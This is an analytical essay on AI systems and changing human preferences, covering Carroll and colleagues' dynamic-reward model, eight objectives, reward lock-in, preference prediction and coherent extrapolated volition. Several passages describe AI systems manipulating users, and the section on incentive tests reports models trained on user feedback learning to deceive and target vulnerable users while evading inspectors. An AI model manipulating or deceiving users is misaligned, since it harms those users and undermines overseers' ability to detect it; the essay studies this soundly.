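$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\} \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of outside situations and $A$ is the set of actions the AI can take. $\Theta$ is the set of the person's possible states of mind, and each state of mind $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next situation and state of mind, given the present ones and the AI's action.

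Ruth's preference about giving is unformed, and the odds of how it forms depend on which appeals the assistant lets through. The model can represent cases like this because the action $a_t$ appears in $T$.

Carroll and colleagues assume that $\Theta$ and $T$ are known. In practice somebody would have to learn them, and it is hard to see how anyone could list all the people Ruth might become. But the assumption helps their argument, because any difficulty that remains when both are known can't be due to ignorance of how she would react.

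A state of mind includes beliefs, moods and appetites as well as values, so the model doesn't distinguish changes in Ruth's values from other changes in her mind. Carroll and colleagues grant that this can be awkward. A man who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another one, but few people would say his values had changed.

Each reward function scores every possible step, including steps that occur when the person is in a different state of mind. Ruth at 30 can give a low score to running a department at 50 even if she assumes she will enjoy it by then. A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it maximises the expected total score under $R_\theta$, with every step scored by that same function even if the person changes along the way.

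Sometimes one policy is optimal under every reward function the person could reach, so the assistant can follow it without anyone deciding which reward function should count. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the DR-MDP normatively ambiguous.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His scores depend on his state of mind:

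| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

The best policy under natural Bob's scores is never to show him the material, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, but the best policy under influenced Bob's scores is always to show it, even if he has recovered. No policy is best under both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

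Now suppose the system adds up whatever score Bob gives each step at the time. Over $H$ steps, doing nothing earns $10H$. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step costs 100 at first, while he is still natural Bob, and then earns 100 each time:

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200$$

Influencing Bob scores 0 over two steps, compared with 20 for doing nothing, and 100 over three steps, compared with 30. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob against his initial wishes. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to optimizing this objective, because their reward is usually the user's clicks or viewing time at each moment.

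This result can be defended on the ground that Bob's later satisfaction outweighs his initial horror, but only if the two Bobs' scores are on a common scale, and nothing in the learning process ensures this. Carroll and colleagues add that natural Bob could object that −100 was far too small a penalty for a plan lasting years, and raise it in proportion. Influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and so on without end. This is a good reason to distrust reported scores, though someone who believes preferences have true intensities could say that both Bobs would be exaggerating.

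Another of their examples is harder to explain away, because both selves would rather the system did nothing. The original self scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Doing nothing for ten steps earns 50, but influencing the person nine times and then stopping earns $0 + 8 \times 20 + 25 = 185$. Maximising the total therefore overrides a preference both selves share, because the influenced self gives higher scores to everything. A defender could still say that it is good to be the more easily pleased self, but neither self has endorsed that judgement about welfare.

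### The eight objectives

Each of the eight objectives specifies whose scores count at each step. Once someone has chosen one, the DR-MDP becomes an ordinary MDP with a fixed target, provided the system can record what has happened so far. The normative difficulty therefore lies in choosing the objective.

In the table, $r_\theta(t)$ is the score of step $t$ under state of mind $\theta$. The person's state of mind is $\theta_0$ at the start, $\theta_t$ at step $t$ and $\theta_H$ at the end. The policy of doing nothing is $\pi_{noop}$, and $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score of policy $\pi$ under $R_\theta$. All the sums are expected values.

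| Objective | What the AI maximises | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$ | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Converts Bob |
| Final | $\sum_t r_{\theta_H}(t)$ | People judge best in hindsight | Rewards any influence that makes the last self approve |
| Initial | $\sum_t r_{\theta_0}(t)$ | An AI that ignores later changes has no reason to cause them | Can hold people in place, or change them for the worse |
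| Natural shifts | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{noop})\, r_\theta(t)$ | People should be free to grow as they would have without the AI | Can't help them do better than that, and can still change them for the worse |
| Constrained real-time | $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$, using only policies that leave the chances of each course of $\theta$ as they are under $\pi_{noop}$ | With influence ruled out, real-time scores are safe | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |
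| Myopic | $r_{\theta_t}(t)$ for the next step only | An AI that can't look ahead can't plan to exploit changes | Some harmful influence pays at once, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged | $\sum_t r_{\theta^*}(t)$ for one chosen $\theta^*$ | If one self is right, the AI should serve it | Someone has to choose that self, and serving it can turn the person into another |
| ParetoUD | No single sum. Needs $EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{noop})$ for every $\theta$, and no other such policy may be better for one self and at least as good for all | No possible self should be worse off than without the AI | Often permits only doing nothing |

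"UD" stands for unambiguously desirable. Privileged reward covers proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition, which would follow what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

Carroll and colleagues match several existing training methods to these objectives, though only loosely and under simplifying assumptions. RLHF can fit two of them, depending on what counts as a step. If each word of a chatbot's reply is a step, RLHF resembles final reward, because the rater judges the reply after reading all of it and may have been swayed while reading. If each whole reply is a step, RLHF resembles myopic reward, because training considers only the next reply.

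Final reward is the objective most permissive of manipulation. An assistant optimizing it would convert Bob even over a single step, because the converted Bob values that step at 100, whereas the natural Bob would value being left alone at 10. In the terms used for learning processes, this objective is about as riggable as possible.

Final reward relies on people seeing more clearly afterwards, but they may not notice that they have been manipulated. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated several options before and after talking to an AI agent. Those who talked to a manipulative agent came to rate the best option lower and the harmful one higher. But they rated the manipulative agents much as other participants rated a neutral one on all three qualities they were asked about. A system that learned from such people's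 final judgements would therefore get little sign that it had manipulated them.

### Derek, who wants to be a poet

Under the initial reward objective, the AI counts only the scores Bob gave at the start, so it gains nothing by converting him. Carroll and colleagues show, with an example adapted from Parfit, that this remedy doesn't generalise.

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't doing anything about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would come to hate the life. An assistant that maximises his initial scores will push him into poetry and keep pushing, because the initial Derek wants that above all. The new Derek scores each step of this life at −10, so his total after twenty steps is −200, but the assistant has no reason to let him stop. His preferences changed because he got the outcome he had asked for,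 not because the assistant set out to change them.

An initial self can want things that bring any amount of misery to the later one, so this objective can do arbitrarily badly by real-time scores. The assistant was less clearly wrong to start encouraging Derek. He said he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, so his wish didn't depend on a forecast that later turned out false. A friend might reasonably have encouraged him too. But a friend would stop once Derek had tried poetry, understood it and begged to give it up, while an assistant that serves only the initial Derek would keep pushing him to continue.

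Several of the other objectives work out no better for Derek. Without the assistant he would have remained an ambitious man who writes nothing, so the natural-shifts objective also scores his life by that man's standards, and the assistant pushes him to write. The best policy under final reward is to make him write until the last step and then let him quit. He ends up admiring poets again and approving of the years he spent writing, which he hated at the time.

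Of the seven objectives that don't involve picking a favoured self, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both Bob and Derek alone, and they do so by having the AI do nothing in either case.

### Reward lock-in

Initial reward served natural Bob well, but the outcome depends on when the system learned his scores. If it learned them after he had become a conspiracy theorist, its best policy is to keep showing him the material. If he happens to recover one week and asks it to stop, it will try to convert him again, because his recovery counts as a setback under the scores it learned. Carroll and colleagues use the term reward lock-in for cases where an AI holds a person to a reward function he might otherwise have left.

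Lock-in can also happen in cases less dramatic than conspiracy theories. The paper describes a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences at the start and trains on simulated conversations to satisfy them. If the client begins by endorsing an unhealthy way of thinking, the chatbot may encourage it, even though he would have questioned it on his own.

Asking the user again every year may not fix this, because the assistant can influence the answers. If it has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist all year, he will ask for more conspiracy theories in December. Yearly renewals of Ruth's instruction about nets would be poor evidence for the same reason.

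### How far ahead the assistant plans

Since influencing Bob produced a net gain only from the third step, keeping plans short might prevent such influence. Researchers have disagreed about this, and Carroll and colleagues explain why. Some kinds of influence take many steps, so an AI that plans only a few steps ahead can't discover them. Others bring a loss at first, as with Bob, and a short plan ends before the loss is recovered.

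But an AI that plans only a short way ahead also misses later harm. If it considers only the next step, it will choose a misleading headline that gets a click, even though the reader then becomes disillusioned with everything the site recommends. An AI that plans further ahead will take that loss into account. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. Yet a recommender that plans over months might also learn how to make people addicted, which a short-sighted one could not.

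Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of cases, an AI maximising real-time reward will influence the user if it plans far enough ahead. Suppose the user has two possible states of mind, the change from the first to the second is permanent, and chance plays no part. If the AI can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, every sufficiently long optimal plan includes the change, however much reward the AI loses at first.

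Outside those conditions, the effect of planning further ahead can reverse more than once. In one of their examples, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time. Over five steps, influence totals 4, less than the 5 from leaving the person alone. Over six, it totals 10, more than the 6 from leaving the person alone, and it remains the better choice for plans of up to fifteen steps. Over sixteen, it totals 15 and is worse again, by 1. They also construct a contrived case in which influence is best only when the number of steps is odd. No single planning length is safe for every kind of influence, and a change that removes one incentive to influence the person can introduce another.

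It can also be hard to know how far ahead a system effectively plans. A video site that chooses one recommendation at a time can look myopic and still learn the policy that a long-range planner would have chosen. Such a site might choose each video by predicting how long the user will keep watching in that session, which depends on what the site will recommend afterwards. If engineers keep retraining it on its own results and the predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the long-range planner's policy. Real sites are messier because their users and content keep changing.

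### The same numbers for a trainer and a manipulator

Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Once energetic, she even wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired, though she knows she won't want it then.

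Many people who would never convert Bob would nudge Diana. But the scores, actions and transitions are identical in the two cases, so an assistant whose objective depends only on these must influence both people or neither. If it should protect natural Bob and side with energetic Diana, no objective of this kind can be right about both.

The example is too weak for the argument. Carroll and colleagues rate leaving Diana alone as roughly acceptable and find nudging her hard to assess, so their ratings don't clearly count against an AI that does nothing in either case. Teaching is a better example. A boy might score reading lessons at −100 now and at 100 once he can read. Hardly anyone would defend leaving him illiterate because he objects now.

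Perhaps the description leaves out too much. It omits that conspiracy theories are false and that Diana's trainer conceals nothing from her. With these facts added to the states or the scores, the cases would no longer match. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that anyone could list everything relevant and learn how people score it. Adding the facts also wouldn't settle how much each should matter. Somebody would have to decide that deception counts against a change and openness counts in its favour, which is the kind of judgement the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

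### What "natural" change presupposes

Three of the eight objectives compare the AI's conduct with a policy of doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues define influence by the same comparison. A policy influences Ruth if it changes the probabilities of the possible sequences of her states of mind from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. This includes accidental influence, such as the effect on Ruth if the AI blocks the town's letters only to keep her inbox short.

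The definition presupposes a fact about how Ruth would have developed without the assistant. The model assumes that $T$ supplies this fact, but in practice it is often unclear what doing nothing would be. A recommender has to show something. In the example of the misleading headlines, Carroll and colleagues treated showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a site that ranks posts by users' votes would probably show news, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. Researchers studying whether social media platforms amplify certain content have variously compared a platform's feed with posts in order of date, another recommender, random recommendations, and no platform at all. Each of these would give the user a different "natural" future.

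Even a well-defined baseline may yield only probabilities. Suppose that without the assistant, Ruth would have had a 60% chance of favouring the town at 55 and a 40% chance of favouring nets. Whichever she favoured, she would score a gift to it at 9 and a gift to the other at 3. The natural-shifts objective averages over both women:

$$\text{town: } 0.6 \times 9 + 0.4 \times 3 = 6.6 \qquad\qquad \text{nets: } 0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 9 = 5.4$$

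The assistant therefore gives to the town. Even if the real Ruth has come to favour nets by luck, without the assistant's help, it still gives to the town, because the formula is based on the preferences she might have developed rather than the one she has. If the assistant instead recomputed the baseline each year from her present state of mind, it would respect her preference for nets, but it would also build on the effects of any earlier influence. Carroll and colleagues find that under this kind of replanning, if Bob has already become a conspiracy theorist, he keeps getting conspiracy theories.

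The larger assumption is that what would have happened anyway deserves special respect. Ruth's life without the assistant includes advertising, loneliness and other companies' software. If she had a one in three chance of falling for a swindler's cause without it, the constrained objective requires the assistant to leave that chance at one in three. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this constraint gives up on AI helping people become better than they would otherwise have been, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist.

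The best defence of the baseline is that a company is responsible for how its assistant changes Ruth, but usually not for how she would have changed anyway. That is a decent reason for an assistant to be slow to change her, but it doesn't show that the preferences she would have formed without it are wiser or more her own. A company can also be responsible for its assistant's inaction. If an assistant had managed Ruth's mail for twenty years and suddenly stopped, it would be abandoning her after helping to arrange her life.

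A softer alternative permits some influence but caps the amount. *Constructive Alignment* does this with a budget for total movement away from the baseline. If nobody can observe the person's preferences directly, one can measure the movement by comparing the choices they would make in a fixed test situation. Under such a budget, Ruth's assistant could show her a few appeals from the town without breaking a rule. But the budget limits the size of a change regardless of its direction, so a move towards literacy uses as much of it as an equally large move towards a conspiracy theory. The limit can therefore only be one condition among several, as it is in that paper.

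### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD, which permits influence as long as no possible self would rather the AI had done nothing. In their example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The AI can encourage either career or do nothing, which leaves Taylor stuck. The cook Taylor might become prefers cooking, the teacher prefers teaching, and the present Taylor would be happy with either. All three think staying stuck is worst, so ParetoUD allows the AI to encourage either career but not to do nothing.

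ParetoUD is progress, because it justifies some influence without anyone having to say which self is right. But it leaves the AI to choose between cooking and teaching. Taylor has no preference between the two until the AI creates one, and the rule lets the AI break the tie in any way. If the AI's maker sold cooking equipment, the AI could break every such tie in the maker's favour and still satisfy ParetoUD.

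ParetoUD also lets any possible self veto an action, including selves who would exist only if the AI behaved badly. Suppose Ruth's assistant could help her learn Italian, which her present self would like, but could also turn her into someone who despises foreign languages. That possible Ruth would rate the lessons as worse than doing nothing, so the assistant can't offer them. Excluding selves that only manipulation would produce requires a way to identify manipulation, which ParetoUD was supposed to make unnecessary.

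ParetoUD can also permit doubtful influence. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always falls one short of his target. An AI can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, and he then drinks two. This counts as optimal under ParetoUD, but they find it hard to say whether it is acceptable. The reward functions score the AI's actions and their results, but can't directly score the change from one state of mind to another. So the man can't express, within the model, that he wants to drink more water but not be frightened into it. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting reward functions evaluate such changes.

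### Tests of the incentives

The examples show that certain objectives would reward influencing the user, but not that models learn to do so in real training. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, similar to the thumbs-up ratings that chat products collect. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, so an inspector who sampled ordinary conversations would probably have missed the manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiment is stronger evidence of what the training rewards than of how real people would respond.

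*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a milder result with a different source of feedback, preference models (the reward models used in RLHF). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write several replies to each prompt and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. Choosing from more replies puts more pressure on the model's weaknesses. They looked for replies with the potential to disempower people, such as deciding a question of values for a user who tries to hand it over. A standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, did not strongly favour these, although raw feedback from users suggested that it would. The prompts were artificial, and the paper warns that such a model may not be enough to prevent disempowerment over longer periods if its training data mostly record how satisfied people are at the moment.

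### Lock-in between users and language models

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the changing reward function could also belong to a whole society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* studies this case and finds that groups can behave in ways that models of single users don't easily predict. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of how a group might get stuck.

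In one mathematical model, $N-1$ people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person gathers evidence privately and also listens to the AI, whose opinion summarizes what all the people think. Each person treats the AI as an independent source, though it learned partly from her, so she counts her own evidence twice. The AI then learns from her inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone.

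Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Each trip around the loop multiplies the echoed confidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this factor is below 1, the echoes shrink and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of whatever its early evidence suggested. With 100 people, this happens if both weights exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust an opinion less when it comes from a larger group, and that fact-checking and independent sources of AI knowledge counteract the feedback.

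They also ran simulations of 100 copies of a small language model with opinions on a contested topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority" that they treated as an expert, but whose only information was the group's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the opinion scale. However, the copies followed instructions about how much to trust the authority, so the simulations are weak evidence about people.

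Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of real conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT, measuring the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one, as the researchers had predicted. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They aren't sure what caused the drops, and people may have started using the new versions for different tasks. Writing about fewer ideas also doesn't mean that someone has become unable to change their mind.

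The mathematical model concerns beliefs that can be true or false, and defines lock-in as settling on a false one. If Ruth has no preference yet about her giving at 55, her case is different, because there is no true value for her and the assistant to get wrong. But the same double counting could still make her certain. With one person and one AI, the condition for runaway confidence is $\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$, so at least one of them must give the other's view more weight than its own. An assistant built to defer to Ruth might well do that, and after twenty years of good advice she might do the same. If she remarks at 36 that she supposes the town matters more, the assistant may repeat it to her as something it has learned about her. By 55 both could be sure of it, mostly because of that one remark.

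## Predicting or extrapolating what a person would come to value

A designer who can't decide which of Ruth's selves to serve might hope to find out in advance where her values are heading. A machine could predict the answers she will actually give at 55. It could instead work out what she would want if she were better informed and had thought for longer, or extend the concepts and preferences she has now to cases she hasn't met. Asking Ruth when she is 55 would check only the prediction, because she may never become the better-informed person, and extending her concepts is partly a decision about what they should cover.

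### Predicting a person's answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulations of 1,052 American adults. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, from childhood to views on current issues. They then completed the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), a personality questionnaire and some economic games for real money. The researchers gave a language model this material without the answers it had to predict, and told it to answer as that person. Two weeks later, the participants answered again. The revised version of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, gives these results for 150 survey questions:

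| Method | Answers that match the person's own |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

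Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by people's own consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the earlier figures for this experiment on that scale, 0.83 with the interview alone and 0.86 with survey answers added. The newer averages give $72.8/79.5$, or about 0.92. But this ratio flatters the models. Giving everyone the most common answer requires no knowledge of anybody, and it scores $59.3/79.5$, or 0.75. A stricter measure counts only the improvement over that baseline:

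$$\frac{72.8 - 59.3}{79.5 - 59.3} \approx 0.67$$

By this measure, the interview and survey answers take the model two-thirds of the way to matching people's own consistency, while demographic facts take it about a twentieth of the way.

Other studies report similar accuracy and give the same reason for caution. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes simulations based on more than 500 answers per person. They predicted people's answers correctly 71.7% of the time, which is 87.7% of the rate at which people were consistent with themselves, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models predicting personality could have a low average error while staying close to what is typical of the population. GPT-4 did best, but only for some traits. Park and colleagues tested directly whether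 their simulations captured the individual or only what is typical. Simulations based on demographics agreed with a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. For simulations that also used interview and survey answers, the figures were 64% and 73%, so those simulations had captured something individual.

A model that predicts people's answers as accurately as they repeat them on a retest could still improve. Suppose every question had two options, and Ruth gave her usual answer with probability $p$ and slipped at random otherwise. Two of her answers to the same question would agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.795 when $p$ is about 0.88. A model that always predicted her usual answer would match her 88% of the time, more often than she matches herself. The 88% is only an illustration, because many of the survey questions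 had more than two options.

The economic games show that a failed prediction is weak evidence that a person has no stable preference. No simulation predicted people's choices better than guessing the average choice, and the interviews didn't help. Yet the choices were stable, since participants played much the same way two weeks later (their choices correlated at 0.90). If a machine fails to predict Ruth's views at 55 on giving, she might have had no preference at 30, or the machine might be poor at this kind of question.

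Success would be more informative. Suppose a machine used records of Ruth at 30 to predict her answers at 55, and matched them about as often as she repeats them herself two weeks later. For those questions, the gap between her instruction and her later wishes would have come from ignorance, because the records contained enough to predict those wishes. No study covered here comes close to testing this. Park and colleagues' simulations predicted answers that people gave within about two weeks of the interview. Their accuracy shows that much of what someone thinks now can be inferred from other things they say now. In the kidney experiment, people with unstable judgements were harder to predict even over days.

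A test over decades would also need to guard against assistants that make their own predictions come true. If Ruth's assistant predicts that she will prefer nets and then blocks the town's letters, it will probably be right. Researchers could seal one forecast per person and then randomly assign people to assistants with different policies. If the forecasts were accurate under every policy, the preferences were probably settled at the start. If the machine could predict well only after learning which assistant each person had, it would have learned how people respond to an assistant, and the preferences would have been open at the start.

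One practical compromise is a simulation that asks the person when it is unsure. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a model answered survey questions for a person only when it was more than 75% confident, and the person answered the rest. The model answered 51.1% of the questions, with an average error of 0.97 on a seven-point scale. Ruth's assistant could work the same way, but its confidence would measure how predictable her answer was, so it could be very confident even if her answer was predictable because it had blocked the town's letters for twenty years.

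### Patients who cannot speak

Doctors already need such predictions when a patient is unconscious. They usually ask a relative, and a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other surrogates guessed patients' wishes correctly about 68% of the time. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler have proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use what similar people say they want to estimate what a patient wants. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personal version, a language model trained on material such as the patient's writings and past decisions. Park and colleagues' results give some support to the personal version, since using demographic facts was barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer. But they asked about politics, religion and family, so it is unclear how well their results apply to decisions about ventilators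 and feeding tubes.

Critics object that using a predictor could mean treating Ruth according to what women of her age and education tend to want, which may have nothing to do with her own reasons. Defenders can reply that relatives guess too, often from their own wishes, and that nobody proposes to overrule a clear directive. This reply seems right for patients who left no instructions. A prediction is only evidence of what a patient would want, and it is most useful when she never made the decision herself.

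Checking the predictor's accuracy is harder, because developers would have to score it on what people say while they can still answer, and most of those people have never lived with the condition in question. If healthy people overestimate how miserable it is to depend on others, a predictor with a perfect score would reproduce that mistake. It could correct a husband who misjudges what Ruth would say, but not Ruth's own misjudgment of what living with the condition would be like.

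### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) opens with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. He then proposes that a very powerful AI should first work out the volition of all humanity, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further in each other's company. The AI would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

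Most questions are harder than Fred's. Yudkowsky also imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and asks what this Fred would want in an AI's code. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and Yudkowsky grants that different possible Freds would probably write different AIs.

He has three terms for what can go wrong. "Spread" means the extrapolation is unpredictable, as when Ruth has a 60% chance of coming to favour the town and a 40% chance of coming to favour nets. "Muddle" means her extrapolated wishes contradict themselves. His example is a person who wouldn't want a banana if given one but would complain if not given one. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person now. Ruth would readily agree with a short-distance extrapolation when she heard it. She would need long education and argument to see a medium-distance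 one, and would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky counts an outcome as spread whether it is truly random, fixed but unknown, or fixed but too hard to compute. The term covers both a preference Ruth hasn't formed and one she has but the AI can't find. He wants the AI to hold back in either case, so the difference may not matter for safety. It does affect what to do next, because more computing power could remove only the spread that comes from ignorance.

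Where spread is large, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If spread and muddle grow too great, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky also wants it to be easier for extrapolated selves to forbid something than to demand it. An 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't follow is a poor reason to fill our lives with it, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it all. Similarly, a 60% chance that Ruth will favour the town wouldn't justify sending her money there now, though it might justify advising her against an irrevocable pledge to nets.

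He concedes that enough spread would defeat the proposal, because nothing would then count as what humanity wanted. He hopes that crowds are easier to predict than individuals. The AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something, even if it couldn't predict which people. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, keeps the restriction to what most people would predictably want, and gives as an example of likely agreement that nearly everyone might want not to become paperclips. Agreement of that kind may be enough for emergencies, but it doesn't settle the question of Ruth's tithe.

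Yudkowsky wants the question to have an answer that is a matter of "simple fact". One could imagine adding knowledge to someone's mind, having her think for a year, or seeing what she believes after growing up for another fifty. Once the procedure is fully specified, there may be a fact about the result, or at least about the odds. But somebody has to choose the details, such as which knowledge to add first and whom she spends the fifty years with. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions could lead to different stable endpoints, each the best by its own criterion, and he is content with any that gives people a good place to live. This is reasonable for a rescue plan, but it means that people need not have already wanted the endpoint in any deeper sense than they wanted the alternatives.

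### The fully informed adviser

Philosophers have used a similar idea to define what is good for a person. As Dorsey summarises it, my good depends on what I would desire with, say, full information or full experience, instead of on what I do desire. In Peter Railton's version, Ruth's good depends on what a fully informed Ruth, acting as an adviser, would want the actual Ruth to want. This allows for the two having different needs. A fully informed Ruth would have no use for a map, but she would want the actual Ruth to carry one.

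David Sobel objected in 1994 that the adviser would have to know what each possible life is like from the inside, and that having lived some lives can prevent her from knowing others in this way. His example is an Amish person who doesn't know what else society offers. Someone who has already lived many different lives can't experience Amish life as that person does. The adviser might instead live each life, forget it before living the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that this would give her a reliable verdict, since each remembered life came with its own way of judging lives, and the shock of recovering them all could distort her judgement. He adds that such an adviser might see Ruth's limited existence as we see life with severe brain damage, and wish for it to end.

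Connie Rosati argued a year later that people take in information through their own personalities. A timid person and a bold one can learn the same facts about mountaineering and appreciate different things in them. An adviser able to appreciate every possible life would need a range of capacities that no ordinary person has. Ruth might not recognise herself in this adviser, and she could fairly ask why a stranger's wishes should determine what is good for her.

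Both objections are strong against *full* information but much weaker against modest corrections. Ruth can learn that her charity wastes its money without having been Amish, and she would still be herself afterwards. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that, in ordinary life, a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept. Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked that idealisation can play very different roles in such theories. It may work as a way to catch Ruth's mistakes but fail as a definition of what is good for her. Modest corrections leave many questions unanswered, though, including most of those on which Ruth has no view yet.

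### Two arguments in two orders

Information can also affect people differently depending on when they get it. Suppose Ruth is 35, undecided between nets and the town, and about to read two essays. The first gives Peter Singer's argument that ignoring distant deaths is like walking past a drowning child to save your shoes. It concludes that distance doesn't matter morally and that the stronger pull of people nearby is a bias. The second argues that Ruth's feeling of special duty to those who helped raise her is as strong as any moral evidence can be, so a theory that dismisses it must be wrong.

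If she reads Singer's argument first, she learns to distrust feelings of closeness, and the second essay then seems to rest on a bias. If she reads the second essay first, she learns to trust those feelings, and then suspects a hidden flaw in the drowning-child comparison because its conclusion conflicts with them.

Let $x$ be her leaning, positive for nets and negative for the town. Suppose each essay moves her 2 points its own way, but only 1 point if she already leans the other way. Starting from 0, she goes

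$$0 \to 2 \to 1 \quad \text{(Singer first)} \qquad\qquad 0 \to -2 \to -1 \quad \text{(Singer second)}$$

She can read the same pages and end up on either side. Rereading them, in whatever order, moves her a point further in the direction she already leaned. After ten years of this she would be very sure of her view, and could honestly say that she had considered both sides many times.

A defender of extrapolation can answer that the order effect is a mistake. In probability theory, the chance that a hypothesis is true given two pieces of evidence doesn't depend on which came first. If Ruth gave both essays full weight, she would finish at 0 either way. This is a good answer if she was tired when she reached the second essay. But the first essay changed her view of what counts as evidence. To call one of her discounts a mistake, the defender needs a standard for moral evidence that doesn't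 depend on which essay she read first.

The best reply is to tell Ruth that the other order would have led her to the opposite view. She might then drop both discounts, or look for an argument that doesn't depend on either. People do reconsider when they discover that chance shaped their opinions. But her reaction may depend on which view she holds when she is told, and if she concludes that she is undecided, the result of the extrapolation is that she has no preference. Yudkowsky's AI would presumably try both orders, find spread and leave the decision to her.

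In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers went on to endorse. The experiment involved only minutes of thought, and a year of thought might remove the effect or entrench it.

### DNA and the ideal self

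Vinding also objects to the word "idealise". He says that talk of idealising our present preferences until they answer every future dilemma is like calling the evolution of our ancestors' DNA into human DNA a "DNA idealization". He sees both preferences and DNA as physical systems that change according to what happens to them, with no hidden essence that points to the outcome. He could have strengthened the comparison by adding that the DNA of one ancestral population evolved into both ours and the chimpanzee's, and that nothing in it marked either as the ideal version.

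Unlike DNA, which has no standard for rejecting a mutation, people have views about how they should change, and Vinding's comparison leaves this out. Ruth, for example, can reject an opinion when she discovers that she got it from a swindler. Her present standards therefore rule out some of her possible futures, and an extrapolation that respects those standards isn't arbitrary. But her standards may still allow both the future in which she supports nets and the one in which she supports the town. The comparison is wrong about Fred and his diamond, but it becomes more accurate the further an extrapolation goes beyond what the person's standards cover.

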